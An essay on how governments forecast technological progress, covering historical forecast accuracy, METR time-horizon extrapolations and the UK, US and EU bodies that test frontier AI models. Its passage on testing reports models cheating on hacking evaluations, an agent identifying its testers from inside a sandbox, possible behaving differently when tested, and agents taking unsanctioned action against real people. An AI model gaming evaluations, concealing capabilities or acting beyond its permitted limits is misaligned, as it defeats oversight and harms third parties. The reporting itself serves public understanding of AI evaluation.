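In 1982 Japan's industry ministry began a ten-year project to build a fifth generation of computers, which would reason. The first four generations had used valves, transistors, integrated circuits and then microprocessors. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that the ministry spent 54 billion yen ($417 million) and employed about 100 young engineers. The ministry bet on parallel processing, in which many processors work on a problem at once, and on logic programming, in which people write down facts and rules and the computer draws conclusions from them.

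Shapiro (1992), a computer scientist who had described the project at its start, recalled that it aimed to build systems for the major computer applications of the following decade. It was also meant to raise Japan's prestige and answer the charge that the country only exploited other people's ideas. The plan had a sensible basis, since companies were starting to buy "expert systems", programs that gave advice by applying rules collected from specialists. But many American researchers preferred other programming languages and doubted that logic was the right foundation.

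Foreign officials took Japan's plan more seriously than the doubts about it. Asia Business Daily's *1980s Japan 5th Generation Computer Project* describes an intense reaction in the United States, which feared losing its economic lead. American companies set up a joint research institute in Texas, and the Pentagon began a programme whose goals included self-driving vehicles. The Pentagon programme spent about $1 billion over ten years, more than twice the cost of the Japanese project. Britain responded in 1983 with the Alvey programme, worth about £350 million, of which the government paid more than half. Alvey revived British AI research a decade after the Lighthill report, though its organisers called the subject "intelligent knowledge-based systems", reportedly because "artificial intelligence" still had a bad reputation.

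The Japanese engineers did build working machines. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the enormous gains from parallel processing and the use of logic to design hardware and software together. But hardly anyone bought the machines. Ordinary processors were improving so quickly that a specialised machine was out of date soon after its designers finished it. Expert systems were also expensive to maintain because people had to write and correct every rule.

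*Japan's technology policy* (Nakamura and Shibuya, 1996) defends the project as basic research for the benefit of the world that never aimed to make Japanese industry more competitive. That is hard to reconcile with the goal Shapiro quoted, although foreign governments did more than the Japanese to turn the research project into a race. The bet on parallel processing also turned out to be sound, since today's frontier models run on thousands of processors at once. These models can hold conversations and translate, as the planners had hoped computers would by the 1990s, but they learned to do so from examples instead of following rules written by people.

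By the end of the 1980s the American and British programmes had disappointed their sponsors too, and money for AI became scarce again. People still remembered such failures in 2016, when the Obama White House judged that general AI was at least decades away. One of its main reasons was that AI researchers had so often promised too much. They had, but most of the broken promises concerned programs that followed written rules, while the programs that were overtaking people at recognising images by 2016 had learned from examples.

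## Why do governments misjudge the pace of technology?

Well-known mistakes don't show how often governments are wrong. Historians write about the missile gap and the German rocket because those errors were large, and few people study a forecast that was roughly right. To learn whether officials misjudge technology more than others do, researchers have to collect and score a whole set of old forecasts, including the forgotten ones.

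### How often technology forecasts come true

Many forecasts are too vague to score. In 2012 Mullins examined old forecasts for the US Office of the Secretary of Defense. A forecast qualified only if it named a technology, a predicted event and a time frame, so a statement that robotics will become more important would fail (New Space Economy, *BryceTech forecasting retrospective analysis and what it says about predicting technology*, 2026).

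*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, 2013), which Mullins co-wrote, offers the most direct comparison between government forecasts and others. Forecasts in government documents needed more interpretation before their accuracy could be measured, but they came true about as often as other forecasts. Forecasters in general predicted events too early about as often as too late. Numerical methods were best at predicting when an event would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would happen.

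Other researchers have scored different sets of forecasts. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) checked half a century of American predictions. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel of eight judge 100 innovations that the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by 2000. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) had ten senior US Army scientists score 81 predictions about 2020 from publications of the 1990s, including a novel by an army intelligence officer.

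| Scored by | Forecasts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Less than half |
| Albright | 100 predictions from 1967 about 2000 | Less than half overall, about 80% for computers and communication |
| Fye | Up to 10 years ahead | 38–39% |
| Fye | 11 years ahead or more | 14% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military predictions about 2020 | 76% overall, 87% for information technology, 65% for physical technology |

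The gap between 14 and 76 per cent is probably due more to the marking than to the forecasters. Fye counted a forecast as right only if its timing was off by no more than 30 per cent of the predicted interval, so a prediction made in 2000 about 2020 had to come true between 2014 and 2026. Kott and Perconti gave full marks if at least a tested prototype existed anywhere in the world by 2020, however early it had arrived. They also gave part marks and removed the forecasters' caveats before scoring.

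The 76 per cent figure is generous. Its largest omission, which both authors acknowledge, is technologies that nobody had predicted. A forecaster who correctly predicted only one improvement to a tank shell could have scored 100 per cent, but a government is most at risk from the technologies it failed to predict. Both authors worked for the US Army Research Laboratory, and they conclude that such forecasts can guide spending on long-term research. This advice may be sound, and they repeated it to NATO in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025).

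These studies don't show that governments forecast technology worse than other people. They cover only forecasts precise enough to score, and most official statements about AI are too vague for that. Still, the result fits Todd's comparison of AI forecasts, in which the public and the superforecasters underestimated progress most. Officials must therefore get some forecasts wrong for the same reasons as everyone else.

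### Adding and multiplying

One shared cause is exponential growth bias, the tendency to treat exponential growth as if it were linear. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) asked people to continue exponential series presented as numbers and graphs. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give estimates below a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help.

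The Covid-19 pandemic provided a more practical test. In late March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast ran three studies with Americans for *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020). Participants tended to think that the number of cases grew linearly. This time, warning people to avoid the mistake helped. Those who were warned gave higher estimates of the virus's growth and were more willing to support social distancing.

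The participants in these experiments were not officials, but there is some reason to think officials would do no better. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2018) tested politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel for other common errors. The politicians were at least as prone to these errors as other people, and were more likely, for example, to keep investing in a failing project.

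However, officials can extend a series with a spreadsheet instead of judging it by eye. It is harder to know whether the growth will continue, and METR's figures show how much depends on that. The best model had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, which the press rounded up to a working week.

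If the horizon keeps growing by a constant 1.3 hours a month, it will reach 58 hours in two more years. But going from 1 hour to 27 is also about 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. Two more years at that rate would bring 5.7 doublings, which would multiply the horizon by about 52. METR's estimate of the recent doubling time, 3.6 months, gives an even higher figure.

| Assumption | Time horizon in November 2028 | In 40-hour weeks |
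|---|---|---|
| Adds 1.3 hours a month | 58 hours | 1.5 |
| Doubles every 7 months, as it did from 2019 to 2025 | about 290 hours | 7 |
| Doubles every 4.2 months | about 1,400 hours | 35 |
| Doubles every 3.6 months | about 2,700 hours | 68 |

Past data give some idea of which forecasting method to trust. By March 2025 the horizon had grown from two seconds to an hour in six years, an average of about ten minutes a year. A straight-line forecast from there would have put it at an hour and a quarter by November 2026, while a forecast of doubling every seven months would have put it at about seven hours. The measured figure was nearly four times the doubling forecast and more than twenty times the straight-line one.

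That is a good reason to distrust the straight line, but it doesn't make 1,400 or 2,700 hours certain. The doubling time has changed repeatedly. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gives about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, and 3.6 months is about 110 days. It could shorten further as AI does more of the research. It could also lengthen, because companies have been rapidly increasing their spending on training by trial and error, and can't keep doing so once it takes up much of their computing budget.

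The 1-hour and 27-hour figures also come from different sets of tasks. Most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so they could not measure a horizon of 27 hours. METR first enlarged the set to 228 tasks, though it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest. The November update added much longer tasks and some that were more open-ended. The growth from 1 to 27 hours understates the improvement if the new tasks are harder for AI than the original kind would be at the same length, and exaggerates it if they are easier.

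*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI capability has no unit like the degree Celsius, which represents the same amount of change anywhere on the scale. A horizon of 1,400 hours would not mean that a model was 52 times as capable as one with a horizon of 27 hours, and whether AI is improving exponentially depends partly on how capability is measured. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that people who share the graph often imply that AI will soon replace a large share of office workers, although it measures software tasks.

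The horizon may also become less meaningful as tasks get longer. Cotra notes that several people can't usefully share the job of fixing one failing test, but they can divide up a month-long project. If most long projects are collections of shorter ones, models that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage projects of almost any size by passing the pieces among themselves. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly might itself take two months.

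Cotra's own forecasts show that predicting progress is difficult even for someone who knows about exponential growth. Her January estimate of 24 hours was close to the measured 27, but in March she raised it to more than 100, relying partly on a model whose margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The revision seems to have made the forecast worse, although the tasks have changed since.

### What companies keep to themselves

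Officials may also misjudge the pace of AI, even if they read all the public data carefully, because they can't see the best models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that progress at Anthropic has been about 1.9 times as fast as before once internal models are included. Someone who looked only at the company's public models could argue that capabilities had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept their old pace.

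Specialists were surprised too. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up the work by only 15 to 30 per cent in 2026. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might accelerate its own development, wrote in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that AI was "already much better at AI research than I had realized". He now expected AI research to be fully automated sooner, though he was less sure that an explosion of progress would follow.

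Secrecy was only part of the problem. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate that AI was speeding up its research at least 1.5 times. Mowshowitz complains that people inside the companies had been saying such things openly for some time. Many outsiders heard these claims but did not believe them, which is understandable when the person making the claim owns shares in the company.

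An official who assumes that information from inside a company always shows faster progress than public evidence would be wrong. Naam calculates that an extrapolation of METR's chart implied a horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026, at a success rate of 80 per cent. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real work inside the company, which implies an estimate of about 12 minutes. The extrapolation covers the best models from any company, which may explain part of the gap.

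Rivals have often matched a new model within months, so this kind of secrecy can explain why officials are several months behind, but not why an error lasts decades. The solar power forecasts, for instance, stayed too low for about twenty years even though the figures were public. Secrecy would explain much more if companies stopped releasing their best models.

### Advisers with something to gain

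The best evidence that interested advisers mislead governments concerns construction rather than new technology. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects. The estimates were too low in almost nine out of ten cases, and actual costs were on average 28 per cent higher than estimated. Honest estimates should be too high about as often as too low, and should improve with experience, but the underestimates had not shrunk in 70 years. The researchers concluded that people who wanted the projects built had misrepresented the costs.

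AI companies have a similar reason to promise a lot, but the effect on officials is harder to predict. Judging by Todd's comparison, an official who had ignored the company heads for that reason would have made worse forecasts. A company may also play down its progress when discussing a safety problem, as Anthropic did when it called the method of bypassing Fable's safeguards narrow.

Officials can check such advisers by asking each of them for a few predictions about the next twelve months, writing these down and comparing them with what happens. The US Air Force's estimates of Soviet missiles showed that officials should do the same with their own colleagues.

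### Elections and blame

Politicians may neglect distant changes because they will have left office before the changes arrive. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared disaster spending in American counties with votes in presidential elections. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparation, even though a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. Politicians may therefore put off preparing for a disaster even when they understand the risk.

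This is good evidence about what politicians do, but weaker evidence about what they believe. A short term in office may make them less curious, since a minister who can gain nothing from a forecast has little reason to commission one. But career intelligence analysts and International Energy Agency staff, who don't face elections, were wrong as well.

Short terms of office matter most for projects that outlast several governments. War on the Rocks reports that a major American weapons programme commonly takes about two decades to go from concept to first use, while commercial technology forecasts look at most ten years ahead. AI, by contrast, can change a great deal within one term. If AI time horizons keep doubling every 4.2 months, they will double more than eleven times in a four-year term. A politician who ignores AI today may well still be in office when the results arrive.

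Fear of blame could have a stronger effect. Suppose an official thinks there is a probability p that a technology will arrive early. A false alarm costs F, and a missed warning costs M. The official should give the warning if the expected cost of staying silent is greater:

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M)

If failing to warn of a technological advance would harm the country nine times as much as a false alarm, an official should speak up whenever the probability of the advance is above 10 per cent. But the consequences for the official may be different. Colleagues will remember who raised a false alarm, whereas a whole department shares the blame for missing something that nobody else saw. If the two mistakes would hurt the official's career equally, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. Someone who puts the chance at 30 per cent will then say nothing, and if the advance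 happens, the government will appear not to have foreseen it.

Officials can also face harsher penalties for underestimating a threat than for overestimating it. An air force general who fails to warn of an attack may be ruined, while one who overestimates the enemy may get a larger budget. That would produce exaggerated warnings like those of the missile gap. Because fear of blame can explain errors in both directions, almost any mistake can be attributed to it afterward, which makes the explanation hard to test.

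A fairer test would compare what the same officials say in public and in confidence. In the Institute for Security and Technology's survey, American national security staff who answered in confidence gave odds on when AGI would arrive. British ministers who were asked about superintelligence in Parliament gave none. Confidentiality may explain the difference, but these were different people in different countries, and the Americans may have thought more about AI.

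### Is caution a mistake?

Past forecasts give officials some reason for caution. Kahn and Wiener called all 100 innovations on their list very likely, but more than half did not arrive on time. *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), an essay on the economist John Kay's website, notes that we still have no undersea colonies and that automated grocery shops are feasible but unwanted. After 1966, materials, transport and medicines advanced far less than their earlier pace of progress suggested. Exponential growth also ends, as it did for nuclear power in the United States, where forecasters had expected hundreds of new reactors.

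But the same studies give two reasons for being less cautious about AI. Wise found that predictions of no change were about as unreliable as predictions of change, so it is no safer for an official to expect things to stay as they are. Forecasts about computers have also done better than most. Albright suggested this was because computers had been getting steadily cheaper and more capable, a trend forecasters could already see in 1967. Kay's essay also treats electronics as an exception, the one field where a projection from 1966 would have been too low.

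This support has limits, since the trend in computing power was much easier to measure than the trend in AI's abilities. Forecasts of AI itself have a poorer record, as Simon's prediction about chess showed. In Wise's study, predictions about a technology's effects were also significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. An official who correctly expects a model to write most software by 2028 should therefore be much less sure how that will affect programmers' wages.

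A stronger defence of caution is that governments can often make plans that work whether or not the technology advances quickly. NNCTA, an American network for technology assessment, recommends choosing national objectives first, then looking for technologies that will very probably help to achieve them. Planners can test their choices with scenarios and war games instead of relying on one forecast.

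Suppose a benefits agency needs new software and a supplier offers a seven-year contract. If the time horizon is 58 hours in late 2028, people will probably still have to plan and supervise most of the work. If it is 1,400 hours, AI may do much of the planning and supervision too, and the agency could be paying far too much. The agency can sign for two years with an option to renew, and insist on owning the code and the tests, without having to decide which outcome is more likely. That will probably cost somewhat more per year if progress is slow, but save a lot if it is fast.

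Other decisions offer no such option. A power station takes years to build, and a medical student's training can't be cut short because AI has turned out to read scans better than expected. A minister deciding whether the public may use a new model can't wait two years to see how dangerous it is. These decisions need an estimate that gives probabilities for slow and fast progress.

Better evidence may come fairly soon. By November 2027, the straight line would give a horizon of about 43 hours, while doubling every seven months would give about 90 hours and doubling every 4.2 months nearly 200. One measurement as uncertain as the one Cotra relied on could not show which projection is right, but testing several models on longer tasks probably could. The benefits agency could plan now to reopen the contract if the horizon passes a set threshold, such as 100 hours. It would then need someone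 to keep measuring the horizon and tell the agency when it passes that threshold.

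## Which institutions tell governments what AI can do?

A benefits agency can promise to reopen a contract when AI passes some threshold, but it cannot measure a frontier model itself. Since 2023 governments have set up several bodies that could do this. Britain and the United States have centres that test models, and the European Union has an office with legal powers over the companies that make them. Two international groups of scientists read the published research and summarise it.

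| Body | Access to models | Staff and money | Legal powers | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Voluntary, usually before release | Over 100 technical staff, £66 million a year | None | Many test results and research papers |
| US testing centre (CAISI, now CAISSI) | Voluntary, before release | $10 million a year | None | Little since mid-2026 |
| EU AI Office | Can demand it for models on the EU market | More than 125 staff, plus a panel of up to 60 scientists | Can restrict or withdraw a model and seek fines | Guidance and a code of practice |
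| International AI Safety Report | None of its own | Over 100 experts | None | A yearly report with updates |
| UN scientific panel | None of its own | 40 experts | None | A yearly report |

Only the EU office belongs to an institution with the legal power to act on its own findings. No government, company or parliament has to act on what the other four report.

### Britain's institute and its borrowed access

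The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began with a meeting at Downing Street in 2023, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak how quickly AI was advancing. Sunak recalls in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace "was surprising even to them". AISI has hired staff from those companies and has priority use of public computers worth more than £1.5 billion. Other countries' institutes, including the American one, use its testing software, Inspect. In April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test Mythos, according to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

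All of this depends on companies' continued cooperation. In September Anthropic reportedly left AISI out of its pre-release tests for the first time, withholding Mythos 5.1 (Kelly (2026), *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Some people in Britain feared that only the US government would review frontier models from then on (Ruberry (2026), *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). About two weeks later, news broke that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had finished with them. The reason was that both companies are American, according to Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. It isn't clear whether Anthropic knew of this request when it withheld Mythos 5.1.

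Britain got its access back after 17 days. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said he was very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but when Bloomberg asked whether the deal would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan (2026), *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

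The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a group of MPs, wants to replace voluntary cooperation with law. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that such cooperation guarantees neither access to new models nor disclosure of incidents, and that nobody has to act when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. In October the government had already proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products, according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026).

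The case against giving AISI legal powers is that companies may tell a regulator less than they tell a research partner. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* warns that making AISI a regulator would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. This is a good reason to give the powers to another body, which could ask AISI to run the tests, but not a reason to have no powers. A more serious limit is that British law only works on American companies that want British customers, and it can't overrule an instruction from the White House. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) concludes that AISI should depend less on early access, and suggests that it set standards for private testing firms and develop ways to trace what AI agents do.

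### The American centre

The United States has nearly all the companies AISI needs access to, but its own testing centre is in poor shape. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc (2026), *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of the centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), now runs both. The administration has renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because "super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI.

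In August members of Congress asked why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. Two former officials have since said that its staff were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics fear that the White House will soften or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think the centre will get more money and attention if it is closer to the president. Both could happen, and outsiders won't know whether the critics are right unless the centre starts publishing again.

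The centre is still doing some work. In July it tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, jointly with AISI, and in October the company Scale published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks it had developed with the centre (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)). NIST has started a separate programme that grades models on data it keeps private so that companies can't train on the answers (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026)). In June a House committee approved a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)), which would prevent a future administration from simply abolishing it.

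The most important American testing job, however, went to the National Security Agency (NSA), which decides which models have hacking abilities dangerous enough to count as "covered" under the June executive order. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that the Pentagon bring in research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have the necessary clearances and don't take money from AI companies. That would slow each review somewhat, which matters when a review may last only 30 days.

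### Europe's powers and the two panels

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest legal powers. Under the AI Act it can demand a company's documents, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, and require the company to reduce a serious risk. The Commission can restrict or withdraw the model, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. The scientific panel can formally alert the office if it suspects that a model poses a specific risk to the EU, and the office then decides whether to investigate. These powers are only four months old, so there is little evidence yet of how well the office will use them. It will have to compete with the companies for people who know how to test frontier models.

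The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and AISI coordinates, describes the evidence without recommending policies. It has no powers and involves no testing. This makes it easy for governments to accept, and ministers use it. When Peter Kyle was Britain's technology secretary, he cited the 2025 edition in a letter to Parliament about AISI to support the point that risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from the people who misuse them.

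The UN General Assembly created its own AI panel in August 2025 and appointed the 40 members in February 2026 over American objections. The panel's reports are for every member state, including the many that have no one to test AI models for them. An official in Nairobi or Lima can't ask Anthropic for early access to a model, and may reasonably prefer a summary from a body in which their country has a vote.

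Both panels rely mostly on published research and report once a year. At the recent pace, time horizons grow about tenfold between editions. The International AI Safety Report has partly addressed this gap by issuing shorter updates between editions. Still, a yearly report is more useful for teaching new ministers how AI works than for warning experienced ones about a particular model.

### How a government tests a model

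A test starts when a company gives testers access to a new model before its public release. The model normally stays on the company's computers. Testers often ask for a version without some of the safety filters, because they want to know what the model can do as well as what it does with them on.

The testers then choose which dangers to test for and design tasks for each one. For hacking, AISI uses short contests in which the model must break into a program and find a hidden piece of text, and longer simulations in which it attacks a mock network step by step. The testers give the model the tools a hacker would use, limit how much computing it can use, and run each task several times.

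Next the testers read the records of what the model did, since its score can be too low or too high. A model may fail because a tool broke, or succeed by finding the answer somewhere instead of working it out. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. The testers compare the corrected results with those of earlier models and send them to the company, which may fix some of the problems before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way. Ministers get a briefing, and the public may get a shorter version.

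In Britain, the company then decides what to do, because the government has no power to stop a release.

### Where a test can fail

Testers may get the model too late to affect whether the company releases it. METR needs at least a week or two for each evaluation, so a 17-day hold like the one in September could use up all the time AISI would have had before a release. Late results can still help a bank repair its software.

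Some tests are too narrow, such as the NSA's, which covers only hacking. Even within hacking, the result depends on how much the tester spends. AISI found that raising the limit on computing changed how capable the models appeared and how fast AI seemed to be advancing. It warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026)). An agency with $10 million a year is therefore likely to underestimate what the models it tests can do.

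More money would solve only part of this problem. METR's main warning, in the title of its November 2026 report, is that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure". Testers have little data on how long people take to do week-long tasks, and a computer can't mark open-ended work. When a model passes every task in a test, the testers know only that its ability is above the top of their scale. A minister who reads "passed all tests" two years running might think that AI hadn't improved.

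Models may also detect that they are being tested. In April AISI put an AI agent in a sealed-off environment, and the agent worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its staff. A model that can recognize a test could behave better during it or hide what it can do.

Testing can cause harm. In the summer of 2026, AISI gave agents access to the open internet for a routine hacking test, and they took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations (AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*). According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, most of the activity came from an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, and it was more severe than the institute had anticipated. AISI disclosed the incident, later published an investigation of why the model had done it, and tightened its security. The episode was an embarrassing failure, but the government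 learned something about current models that a safer test might not have revealed.

Testing before release misses models that companies never release. A company can use a model internally for months, including to build the next one, without giving any government a reason to ask for access to it. The MPs list internal use among the gaps in British law. The EU's powers mainly cover models that companies put on the market, so they probably don't close this gap either.

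Open-weight models pose the opposite problem, because foreign testers usually see them only after release, when nobody can recall them. But tests of closed models can give advance warning. AISI found that two recent Chinese models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that pattern holds, officials who learn in April that a closed model is dangerously good at hacking can expect a similar model to be available for anyone to download between August and November. A rough deadline like this is more useful to a hospital's IT department than a general warning, though Mythos may have been too far ahead to fit the pattern.

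Finally, the findings may stay secret. There are good reasons to withhold some details, since a full account of how a model broke into a network would help criminals do the same. But secrecy can also keep the conclusions from people who need them. Even British MPs had trouble getting a meeting. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) asked to meet AISI in July, and its request went unconfirmed for almost two months. By contrast, the public could read the AI Security Institute's letter to Andy Burnham (2026) within a day and compare what he said with what his experts had told him.

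### One finding that led to action, and one that did not

AISI published its results on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. Two days later, on 15 April, the technology secretary and the security minister told British business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), that they had to change how they protected themselves. According to Wiggin's *Cyber security government publishes open letter to businesses*, the ministers relied on AISI's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model. The journalist Tom Quinn reports that they also cited AISI's tests as evidence that AI's hacking abilities were now doubling every four months, faster than previously thought.

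Ministers might have written a letter anyway, because Anthropic's announcement had been widely reported. But without AISI they could only have repeated the claims of a company with a commercial interest in the model. Most European regulators were in that position because they couldn't test the model themselves. The letter was a small step, since it asked firms to improve their security but didn't require them to. Still, the link between AISI's test and the ministers' decision is unusually clear.

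A few weeks later AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated attacks from start to finish, but American officials paid less attention to the model's wider release than to that of Mythos. They may have had a good reason, such as better safeguards on GPT-5.5, or they may have been less alarmed the second time. AISI could publish its finding, but it could not make anyone explain why the two models were treated differently after similar results.

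### Forecasts and scenarios

Tests describe models that already exist, so a government that wants to know about 2029 needs something else as well. The April 2026 review of forecasting by the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, is frank about how weak the available methods are. Hardly any long-range AGI forecasts have come due, so nobody knows which forecasters to trust. Models often reach the top of the leading benchmarks within two years, and few independent researchers have checked the calculations that most influence people's expectations. (Language models drafted most of the review's text, under the direction of RAND's researchers.)

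RAND advises using forecasts as scenarios. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and officials could prepare for early AGI in the same way. This works for cheap preparations. A plan for what to do if an AI agent escapes takes some staff time and is worth having whether the chance is 5 per cent or 50. It works less well for expensive commitments such as a power station, for which officials still need probabilities.

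RAND also recommends choosing in advance which events would force a rethink. One of its examples is AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks. In November 2026 METR measured a horizon of up to 27 hours, meaning the length of task that AI completes successfully half the time. Reaching 80 hours, or two working weeks, would take about 1.6 more doublings, or a little under six months at the recent pace. A government that adopted this trigger today might have to act on it by the middle of 2027, although RAND presumably had a higher success rate in mind. RAND warns that yearly assessments would be too slow if AI advances this fast, and wants officials to follow several indicators continuously.

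The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports on a forum that brought about 80 people to the US Capitol in September 2025. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AGI, funded and co-hosted the forum, so the participants' concern is not surprising. They disagreed about when AGI would arrive but thought ordinary benchmarks were a poor guide to strategic risk. They preferred to watch for particular abilities, such as automating much of AI research or working for long periods without supervision. They also thought the American government had no robust plans for a serious AI emergency.

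The federation's policy options include regular war games and a coordination centre modelled on the National Counterterrorism Center, which would combine intelligence and planning from different agencies. The report calls these "no-regrets" actions, meaning they would be worthwhile however fast AI advances. It gives no costs and doesn't rank them, so it offers little help to a department that can pay for only one. War games look like the best value. In June 2026, a ban on foreign users forced Anthropic to switch its model off for everyone. An afternoon's exercise on a faulty safeguard might have shown officials beforehand that a ban would have this effect.

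In the defence act for 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April, under the deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee has to analyse the likely path of advanced AI, including AGI, assess what rivals are doing, and propose how the Pentagon should adopt and control such systems. Unlike AISI's directors, its leaders can act on their own conclusions, at least within the Pentagon. Public records of its work so far are hard to find. Its report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027.
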